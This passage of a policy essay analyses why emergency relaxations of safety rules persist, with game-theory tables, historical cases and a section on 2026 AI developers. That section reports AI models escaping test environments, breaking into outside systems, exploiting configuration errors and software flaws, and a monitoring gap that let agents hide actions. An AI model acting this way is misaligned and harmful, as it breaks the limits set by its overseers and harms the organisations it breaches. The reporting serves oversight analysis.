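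These operators would welcome a rule that bound them both, and they are not lobbying to keep the exemption. They object only to following the rule alone, much as a chicken plant limited to 140 birds a minute might object to competing with plants allowed to run at 175.

### The restoration game

Suppose the table below gives each operator's yearly result, counting both profit and the expected cost of accidents. Operator A's figure comes first.

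| | B restores inspections | B stays relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A restores inspections | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A stays relaxed | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If competitor B restores the safeguard, competitor A gets 3 by restoring it too and 4 by leaving it relaxed. If B leaves it relaxed, A gets 0 by restoring it and 2 by leaving it relaxed. A does better by leaving it relaxed in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had restored it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

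Now suppose that any operator that keeps the safeguard relaxed loses 1.5, which could be from a fine, a higher insurance premium or the loss of passengers who care about inspections.

| | B restores inspections | B stays relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A restores inspections | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A stays relaxed | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Joint restoration is now stable, because an operator that abandoned it would get 2.5 instead of 3. But joint relaxation is also stable, because an operator that restored alone would get 0 instead of 0.5. Any charge between 1 and 2 makes both outcomes stable. With a smaller charge, an operator always does better by staying relaxed, and with a larger one, by restoring.

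The second table explains persistence better than the first. Without a charge, only a law could have made the operators inspect their hulls before the flood. With a charge of 1.5, both could have inspected for years without any law. When the flood comes, both stop at once. After the bridges reopen, the charge that kept them inspecting is too small to make either start again alone.

A's choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will restore with probability p, restoring is worth 3p to A, and staying relaxed is worth 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), so A restores only if p is greater than one half. The ministry can raise p by naming a date on which both operators will resume, or by publishing the operators' dockyard bookings. It could also raise the charge above 2 until both have restored and then lower it to 1.5 again, since at that level neither operator gains by relaxing alone.

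Operators that expect to compete for many years may keep inspecting without any charge if each threatens to stop for good once the other stops. An operator that stopped first would earn 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. Stopping is therefore profitable only if the operator values a profit next year at less than half of the same profit now. The threat works only if each operator can see whether the other is inspecting. It also fails if an operator expects one good year to drive its rival out of business, because the rival could not then carry it out.

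### Races between US states

American states may face a similar choice, because a state that enforces pollution rules strictly could lose factories to one that doesn't. If each state loosens its enforcement to keep up with the others, the result is a "race to the bottom".

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested for a race to the bottom using yearly data on how states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but this could also mean they were copying one another's improvements. In a race to the bottom, a state should loosen enforcement when its competitors are laxer than it is, but have no reason to tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky did not find this one-sided pattern, and Good Authority cited his study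 as casting some doubt on fears of such a race.

In his doctoral dissertation, Konisky found that some states weakened their enforcement in response to economic competition while others strengthened it. For the second group, restoring a safeguard alone must have been worth more than 0, perhaps because voters valued clean air more than the investment they might lose. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, which used a survey of state environmental managers, found that regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. A race to the bottom requires this sensitivity, but regulators can have it without giving way to industry.

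More recent work supports the race to the bottom. Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, and found the one-sided pattern that the 2007 study had not. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Both studies covered air pollution, so the choice of industry alone does not explain the difference. The longer period may have made the pattern easier to detect, or states may have begun to compete harder.

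The studies suggest that regulators watch their competitors and sometimes relax regulation when they do, though many do not. The studies cover ordinary competition, so applying their findings to states coming out of an emergency is an inference. Because federal law sets the standards, competing states can leave the written rule unchanged and enforce it less. Laxity that persists this way is hard to detect by reading the statutes.

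### Anthropic's February 2026 policy

The companies that build the most capable AI models say they face the same problem. Unlike the ferry inspections, their safeguards were voluntary commitments under competitive pressure, and no government had granted the companies an emergency legal exemption. The case is therefore evidence about the restoration game, and only indirectly about what happens after a crisis.

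Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its safety policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

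Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". In terms of the game, Anthropic changed its policy because it expected others to stay relaxed, before it had seen them do so.

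The policy still includes some promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead, and no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
| All competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, with delays if necessary |
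| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise makes sense because a company that is far ahead loses little by restoring a safeguard before others do. The second is a promise to restore if everyone else does. If every developer made this promise, they could all keep it with either strong or weak safeguards, because nobody promises to go first. It also requires strong evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic has three competitors and is 90 per cent sure that each has restored its safeguards, independently of the others, it can be only about 73 per cent sure that all three have.

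Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. Anthropic's post cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". These problems would have made the old promise hard to keep even without rivals. But one executive did cite competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

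In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

If restoring alone were always worth 0, no developer would slow down by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had found that its models also breached outside organizations during tests, and on 31 August it announced that it had halted outside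 cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now bars internet access during that training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the safeguard is stricter than it was before the pause.

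OpenAI has said the September pause hurt it competitively but has not said by how much. Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These decisions fit the game if an incident temporarily makes going without safeguards riskier for the company involved. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's systems can expect more blame for the next accident than its rivals, so it may gain from restoring safeguards whatever they do. The pauses were also short. If a developer leads its rivals by three months, 11 days is about an eighth of its lead.

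Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give Anthropic time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story.

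Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The same story reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks now means losing as much progress as Anthropic would have made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes. Anthropic had told investors in its listing prospectus that such safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*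 (2026).

### Whether rivals can see a pause

A pause encourages others to follow only if they believe it is happening. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including new Claude models on 9 November. A reader of the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

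Outside evaluators could answer such questions. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, who are meant to have the same kind of access as employees. In an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

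Amodei also argues that restoring a safeguard first can benefit a company. Job candidates who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. In the first table, this effect would raise the 0 for restoring alone and lower the 4 for staying relaxed while a rival restores. Anthropic's best evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. But a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by stopping a training run, so rivals may copy the policy but not the stop.

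### Calls for a common rule

If developers prefer to restore safeguards jointly, we would expect them to ask for a rule that binds all of them, and they have. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that each of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that their proposals depend on the others joining in.

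Amodei now wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and to let the government block training or releases. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company will wait if its rivals must wait too. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not fall behind, but its *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition as a way to drive progress and prevent a concentration of power.

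David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, offers a less flattering explanation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones cannot. A company seeking that advantage would also ask for a common rule, so the request alone does not reveal the motive. Anthropic's February policy said regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a waiting period between models would mostly affect the leading companies. Both points count somewhat against Sacks's reading, but the details of any law would matter more.

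The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the other steps require the whole industry to take part.

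Even an American law would leave the same problem between countries. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than a lead of that size allows. He and his colleagues would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

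## Which explanations fit the historical cases

Almost any of the eight explanations could account for a ferry exemption that is still in force ten years after the bridges reopened. Choosing between them requires facts that only one predicts.

Lobbying and sunk investment are the easiest explanations to confuse, because a firm that has spent money on an exemption usually lobbies for it too. If lobbying is enough to keep an exemption in place, exemptions should survive wherever a few firms gain a lot, even if those firms spent nothing to use them. If sunk investment matters, exemptions should be more likely to survive when firms have spent more money that they cannot recover. Of two operators that each save $500,000 a year, the one that has sold its spare ferry should then fight harder to keep the exemption than the one that kept its ferry.

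If officials keep exemptions for their own convenience, exemptions that let officials decide case by case should last even when no firm asks for them. If exemptions persist because nobody is paying attention, those without an expiry date should survive until somebody notices them, then end quickly. If firms resist restoring a safety rule because they fear losing ground to competitors, we would expect them to ask for the rule back and obey it without much resistance once it also binds their rivals.

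If normalization is the cause, the people using an exemption should sincerely believe it is safe, and their private papers should match their public statements. If firms are merely lobbying, they may have doubts on file. If forgetting is the cause, long-serving staff should object and recent recruits should not. If the cause is a loss of inspectors, the rule should return in law, but conduct should lag until the agency has hired and trained new ones.

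### Longer working hours in the Second World War

The pandemic cases often have several of these features. Hospitals that treated patients at home had invested, lobbied and gathered evidence of safety, so their success does not show which of the three mattered. Wartime relaxations of American working-hours laws had a different combination of features.

In 1941 New York's governor, Herbert Lehman, allowed the state's Industrial Commissioner to lift limits on long days, night shifts and seven-day weeks, according to the New York State Archives' *War Emergency Dispensation Committee*. Manufacturers had to apply individually, and each permit lasted six months. The legislature approved the procedure in January 1942 and retroactively validated earlier permits. It extended the scheme to all essential civilian industries in 1943, and later to workers aged 16 and 17. A committee of two labour leaders,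 two industrialists and a legislator handled cases involving these minors and limited them to ten hours a day and 50 a week, with no work after midnight. Inspectors visited each business before it could get a permit, and approval was far from certain.

New York made none of these changes permanent. It ended the permits for minors on 1 September 1945, the day before Japan signed its surrender, and abolished the rest on 31 October.

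Other states seem to have designed their relaxations in a similar way. *Labor Laws and Their Administration, 1943* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1945) prints a speech by Voyta Wrabetz of Wisconsin's Industrial Commission, who led an association of state and other labour officials. He said that states were granting relief only to individual plants, for limited times and not beyond the emergency, and that basic standards would be "automatically reinstated" afterwards. This was a forecast by an official defending his colleagues' work. Wrabetz also argued that officials should refuse any relaxation that would reduce output over time. Industrial accidents had cost the country more than 263 million days of work in 1942, so even the war effort gave officials a reason to limit exemptions. *State Labor Laws for Women* (1945) describes one state's war production act, which let the governor relax a labour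 order for an employer only if an inspection showed that the war effort required it.

The federal government also relaxed its own rules. *Executive Order 9441* (Roosevelt, 1944) suspended the eight-hour limit for labourers and mechanics whom the Veterans' Administration employed on public works essential to the war. It kept their right to overtime pay, so each use of the exemption costs the employer extra. If overtime is paid at time and a half, a 12-hour day costs 14 hours' wages, while splitting those hours between two workers costs 12. An employer will pay the difference when workers are scarce but has a reason to stop when soldiers come home. The ferry ministry could copy this by charging operators for every inspection they skip.

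Roosevelt's order relied on the national emergencies he had declared in 1939 and 1941, which President Truman did not end until April 1952. A suspension with no other end date could therefore have remained lawful for more than six years after the war. New York's permits, by contrast, expired every six months.

New York's relaxations ended within weeks of the peace, even though several conditions that might have prolonged them were present. Employers had some of what the lobbying explanation requires, since each had a valuable permit and a date on which it would lose it. Officials had four years in which to start renewing permits by habit, and a discretionary power they might have wanted to keep. At a turnover of 15 per cent a year, nearly half the staff of a factory or a labour department would have arrived since 1941. Identifiable beneficiaries, renewable permits and a few years of staff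 turnover are therefore not enough to make an exemption last. The permits may even have helped employers remember the rule, because they had to ask for relief from it every six months.

The case is less useful for deciding which obstacle mattered most. The permits expired by default. Unions had also feared, even before Pearl Harbor, that war would erode the working conditions they had won in the 1930s, according to *World War II Labor Measures*. And when the army stopped ordering shells, many employers no longer needed a night shift. None of the eight explanations covers that last point, but an exemption is much easier to end when its holders no longer need it.

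### The cases side by side

The first ten exemptions in the table began in an emergency. The last three cases did not, but they are among the best-documented examples of a safety standard weakening.

| Case | Expiry date | Organized beneficiaries | Sunk investment | Outcome | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York working hours, 1941–45 | Six months per permit | Manufacturers | Probably little | Ended in 1945 | The state stopped all permits |
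| Truck drivers' hours | Yes, renewed several times | Trucking companies, with little to lose | Little | Ended in October 2022 | Agency let it lapse |
| EPA relief for missed monitoring | None at first | Industrial firms | Little | Ended in August 2020, with data lost for good | Agency set a date after objections |
| Hand sanitizer on flights | End of health emergency | None | None | Ended in May 2023 | Expiry |
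| Video appointments across state lines | End of state emergency | None, since patients were scattered | Little | Ended in most states by 2022 | Expiry |
| Takeaway alcohol | Varied by state | Restaurants | Little | Permanent in 29 states and the District of Columbia by mid-2024 | Still in force in most of these places |
| Hospital care at home | Yes, extended five times | Hospitals | Large at a few hospitals | In force until 2030 | Not ended |
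| Copied weight-loss drugs | End of shortage | Compounders, opposed by two drug makers | Suppliers and customer base | Mass copying lost its legal basis in 2025, but altered copies stayed on sale | FDA decision that a court declined to block |
| Nursing-home inspections | None | Nursing homes | None | Allowed again from August 2020, but most of the backlog lasted over five years | Agency |
| Drug-factory inspections | None | Drug makers | None | Resumed in 2021–22, with totals slightly below 2019 in 2025 | Agency |
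| Faster chicken lines | Yes, extended repeatedly | Poultry companies | Unclear | In force, and proposed as the general rule | Not ended |
| Faster hog lines | None | Pork companies | Unclear | Limit restored in 2021, then a trial at six plants | Court |
| Shuttle O-ring damage | Review before each launch | NASA and its contractor | Existing booster design | Accepted until 1986 | Accident |

Two of the ten emergency exemptions remain in law, at least in many places. Three more, the one for copied drugs and the two suspended inspection programmes, ended in law but had lasting effects in practice. The other five ended in law, though this does not prove that every firm returned to its earlier practices.

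The most useful comparison is between the exemptions for takeaway alcohol and for long hours in wartime New York. Both had organized beneficiaries, expiry dates and little sunk investment, yet 29 states made the alcohol exemption permanent and New York kept none of its permits. So firms can keep an exemption without having invested much in it. The cases differed in opposition, which was stronger in New York, and in demand, since people still wanted to take drinks home after the pandemic.

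The waivers that allowed video appointments across state lines help to separate the effect of an exemption's merits from the effect of its defenders. Patients liked the appointments, and there was a reasonable case for keeping them, but the waivers lapsed in most states. Hospitals and restaurants also had popular exemptions, and they had trade associations to argue for extending them.

The lobbying explanation fits the cases well, since both surviving exemptions had organized beneficiaries. But eight of the ten exemptions had them, so the support is limited. Even if organization made no difference, both survivors would come from those eight about 62 per cent of the time. The simplest version of the inattention explanation fits badly, because all three exemptions that began without an expiry date ended in law, while both survivors had one. However, two of those three were agencies' suspensions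 of their own inspections, which an agency is unlikely to forget, so they are a weak test of the explanation.

### Why notorious cases mislead

A forgotten exemption leaves few records, so it will seldom appear in the table. Poultry waivers produced petitions, lawsuits and a worker study because people were fighting over them. The evidence is therefore skewed towards explanations that involve conflict, and exemptions may persist through inattention more often than it appears from the table.

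The same bias distorts estimates of how often exemptions persist. Suppose a crisis produces 800 exemptions and 40 of them, or 5 per cent, outlast it. If writers describe half of those 40 but only 2 per cent of the rest, the literature will contain 20 exemptions that persisted and about 15 that lapsed, and a reader would conclude that most exemptions persist.

Collecting more surviving exemptions does not help to identify causes either, because it leaves out the ones that ended. Suppose 32 of the 40 survivors had a trade association behind them, and so did 608 of the 760 others. The survivors alone would seem to be strong evidence for lobbying, but the share is 80 per cent in both groups, so having an association made no difference.

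Academic research has a related weakness. In *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed 428 studies and noted that researchers often explain what follows a crisis after the fact, with reasons specific to one case. Their review included only studies that discuss how a crisis and a change are related, so it probably covers few measures that ended on schedule. It also excluded crises inside firms, which may suspend their own tests.

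A fair sample would start from a list that officials compiled before anyone knew which exemptions would last. For the Second World War, the Labor Standards Division's *Labor legislation. Experience of States with war relaxations of labor laws*, a federal report from December 1945, may come close to this. For the pandemic, the 800 or more loosened rules that campaigners counted would be a start, but the campaigners wanted rules removed and may have left out exemptions they disliked.

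Researchers would draw exemptions at random from the list, fix in advance what counts as the end of the emergency, and check each one at the same interval afterwards. They would need to record:

- its legal form and expiry date
- who gained, who objected and how much firms spent
- whether the original rule was already loosening before the crisis
- what firms did after the rule returned, as well as what the law said

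The sample would also have to be large. Suppose 15 per cent of exemptions with organized beneficiaries persist, compared with 5 per cent of those without. Researchers would need about 140 exemptions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Separating the effects of lobbying and sunk investment would take more exemptions, because researchers would have to find some with one and not the other.

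### Tests of the ratchet effect

Economists have tested Higgs's ratchet on larger samples, but the tests below measure government spending or new restrictions, not relaxed safety rules.

*Cyclical ratcheting in government spending* covers wealthy OECD countries from 1975 to 1998. Spending rose as a share of the economy during recessions and fell only partly during expansions, for a net increase of about 2 per cent of GDP. This supports the ratchet for spending, although most recessions are milder than the wars and depressions Higgs had in mind.

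O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, studied all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they had no systematic effect on the size of government but permanently expanded the scope of regulation. They also cite Mancur Olson's 1982 argument that wars can break up interest groups and so make rules easier to remove. If he was right, a severe enough crisis might weaken the lobby for an exemption. The pandemic tended to strengthen such lobbies, for example by giving drug compounders a business worth defending.

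The 69-country study mentioned earlier, which found some signs of a ratchet, covered growth slumps between 1975 and 2015. After a slump, government size and regulation both grew more under left-wing governments. An earlier version of the study, IREF's *And yet it grows*, describes previous cross-country evidence on crises and the size of government as mixed.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises explain much of the long-run growth in government spending. Econlib (2014) quotes his example of Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Sweden alone cannot refute Higgs's theory, which allows for other causes, but it shows why the spending that remains after a crisis has to be compared with the long-run trend.

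For new restrictions, Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She found that the ten she classed as crisis-driven clustered in time, while the other 15 did not. That result is partly circular, since she called a law crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. In her second test, which avoids this problem, the odds that Congress passed any major banking law in a given year were nearly four times as high in those periods as in other years. Crisis-driven laws also had more regulatory content, and more regulation followed them, although the effect was considerably weaker for one of the three crises.

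Romano cites sunk investment as one reason such laws last, but here it protects strict rules. Banks spend heavily to comply, and because that expense keeps new competitors out, large banks have less reason to seek repeal. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, called regulation "a bit of a moat" around the business. A ferry operator that had built its own dry dock might similarly want inspections restored, since its rivals would have to pay for slots elsewhere. Investment made before the crisis can therefore help restore the original rule.

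The pandemic is too recent for a good test. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* reports that regulatory restrictions in American states grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021. The data end while the emergency was still under way, so they don't show whether the added restrictions lasted.

Results like these could hide persistent exemptions. If a state with 10,000 restrictions adds 72 and permanently drops ten safety rules, its total still rises by 0.62 per cent. If a rule remained in law but was not enforced, the count would not change.

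### How the mechanisms combine

The causes take effect at different speeds. On the day the bridges reopen, the ministry may be busy with something else, operators may already be lobbying, inspectors may have left, and officials may fear blame for cancelled sailings. Operators may also not want to be the first to return to the normal rules. Any of these can make a temporary exemption persist.

Normalization and forgetting take longer to have an effect. Years must pass without a sinking before people treat the record as evidence of safety, and after most pandemic exemptions a large majority of staff still remembered the old rule. Unless the emergency lasts for years, these two can only prolong an exemption that something else has kept in place. Sunk investment takes an intermediate amount of time. Operators have little time to sell ferries during a three-month flood, but hospitals had more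 than two years to build home-care programmes before the health emergency ended.

Once an exemption has survived for a while, the slower mechanisms reinforce the faster ones. Mikayla Novak, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues that people who gain from a crisis measure entrench it by mixing self-interest with moral arguments. She is writing about the growth of government, but ferry operators could do the same. In the first year they can only argue that inspections are expensive, but after five years without a serious accident they can also argue, perhaps sincerely, that inspections were pointless. By then the ministry may have nobody who can rebut them.

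If this sequence is right, exemptions become harder to end as they age. A falling rate of repeal would not prove it, because the rate would also fall if some exemptions were easier to end from the start and went first. Suppose half of all exemptions have an 80 per cent chance of ending each year, the other half have a 10 per cent chance, and neither chance changes. In the first year 45 per cent of them end. Most of those left are the ones with a 10 per cent chance, so only 23 per cent of the remainder end in the second year and 13 per cent in the third. Telling the two explanations apart would require following individual exemptions and recording what changed around each one.

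### What has ended exemptions

More of these exemptions ended by expiring than in any other way. Examples are the hand sanitizer allowance and the licensing waivers for video appointments. Expiry worked best when nobody organized to prevent it, because legislators or officials extended the deadline when beneficiaries were organized, as hospitals and chicken plants were.

Lawsuits have had mixed results in ending exemptions. Eight months after a federal court restored the limit on hog line speeds, the agency announced a trial that allowed higher speeds again. After the suit over chicken lines, it reissued nearly all the waivers. An agency that loses because it skipped a procedural step can often complete that step and reach the same decision. Courts were more decisive in the dispute over copied drugs, where the agency involved wanted the exemption to end.

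The Challenger and Columbia accidents, which killed fourteen people, ended NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings and falling foam. Unlike the other remedies, an accident requires the harm to happen, but within a few days it can overcome inattention, confidence based on a lack of past accidents, and the fear of being the first to act.

An end date that binds all competitors is promising but has rarely been tested. New York abolished its remaining wartime permits on a single day, so no manufacturer had to shorten its hours before its in-state rivals did, although out-of-state rivals could still have an advantage. The FDA's final deadlines for copied drugs also applied to whole groups of compounders at once, and some sellers responded by changing the product.

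Objections from outside led the EPA to end its pandemic policy before any disaster or court ruling. The firms that benefited had little to lose if they could no longer miss a few tests, which probably made the decision easier.

### How strong each explanation is

These grades apply only to safety exemptions that began in an emergency, so an explanation that is well supported in other settings can still get a low grade.

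| Explanation | Can it start persistence? | Support | What the grade rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of inspectors and records | Yes, in practice though not in law | Strong for slow restoration | Two suspended inspection programmes and the EPA's missing data |
| Lobbying | Yes | Moderate | Hospital care at home and takeaway alcohol, with chicken lines as a non-emergency case |
| Fading attention | Yes | Moderate | More than 800 state policies, but no confirmed case of a forgotten exemption |
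| Sunk investment | Only if the crisis lasts long enough | Moderate to weak | Hospital care at home, and partly the copied drugs |
| Normalization of deviance | Rarely | Weak here, strong at NASA | One organization and laboratory experiments |
| Competition | Yes | Weak | Conflicting studies of state enforcement and the recent conduct of AI developers |
| Forgetting | No | Weak | Repeated accidents at a few industrial plants |
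| Officials' own interests | Yes | Weak | Presidential emergencies, which are mostly sanctions, with two cases against |

Loss of inspectors ranks first among the explanations because its main prediction came true at both agencies. Inspections lagged for years after the rule returned in law. Older staff shortages explain part of the delay, so the evidence that restoration was slow is stronger than the evidence that the suspensions alone caused the delay.

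Lobbying and fading attention come next, in uncertain order. The evidence for lobbying comes from actual exemptions, but the cases of New York's employers and the trucking companies show that beneficiaries often fail to keep an exemption or do not try. The statistics for fading attention are much better, though they come from referendums. If a fair sample of exemptions included many that had simply never been cancelled, fading attention would rank first.

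Sunk investment ranks lower as an explanation than its theory might suggest, because takeaway alcohol survived with little investment and many hospitals with home-care waivers had hardly used them. Two cases count against the idea that exemptions persist because they serve officials' own interests. The truck regulator let its waiver lapse and narrowed its automatic exemptions, and the wartime powers of New York's commissioner ended with the war. Two agencies are too few to settle the question, and fear of blame could still matter where ending an exemption would cause visible disruption.

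## Which mechanisms would act on relaxed AI safeguards

An agency or company in a hurry could relax at least four kinds of AI safeguard. Developers and their customers test a model before using it. Developers' terms of use rule out some purposes, including some military ones. People approve certain steps before a system takes them, such as a strike on a target. Staff and software monitor AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

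Statutes require few of these safeguards. A company can change its own tests or terms, and an agency can change its own policy. A relaxed AI safeguard will therefore usually resemble the EPA's enforcement memo more than a change in the ferry statute, and outsiders may not notice it:

| Safeguard | How someone might relax it under urgency | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Shorten them, or run them after the model is in service | A thinner report, or none |
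| Limits on military use | Demand contracts without them | The terms, if someone publishes them |
| Human approval | Keep the step but allow only seconds for it | Almost nothing |
| Monitoring of agents | Check only a sample of their actions | Nothing until an incident |

The US military's dealings with AI developers in 2026 are a useful test because the government invoked urgency and several of the mechanisms could apply. But the case is unfinished and much of it is classified, so it can show whether a mechanism's conditions are present, but not yet whether the mechanism will prevent a safeguard from being restored.

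### The power to waive requirements

On 9 January 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy memo. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". He also listed the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate, including obstacles in test and evaluation, certification, contracting and the approvals that software needs to run on military networks. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational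 risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The board cannot waive statutes, but the public text sets few other limits on it. Hegseth set no end date for the board's power and did not say what event would end the race. He did not say what an applicant must show to get a waiver, and he did not ask the board to publish its waivers or check their effects. He did not mention human approval of strikes, so the text neither keeps nor drops it. The memo also has a classified annex on special initiatives.

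This is strong evidence that the conditions for an agency to keep a waiver power are present. It is conjecture that the board will outlast the urgency, and it is hard to say what would count as outlasting it, because the race has no defined finish. The board needs no renewal, whereas presidents must publish a notice each year to continue a national emergency.

Some of the Pentagon's waivers may deserve to last. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticize the Pentagon's haste, but they think the removal of barriers over the past 18 months was long overdue. The department would need test results to find out which waivers were harmless, but the board is allowed to waive testing. Medicare officials avoided this problem with hospital care at home by requiring hospitals to report safety data in return for the waiver.

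### Claude, the ban and the war with Iran

Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI service contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. This escalated a dispute with Anthropic. The government had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed, and Anthropic refused, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*.

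On 27 February Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Kane and Chaudhry write that the military's Central Command used Claude, through a data platform called Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

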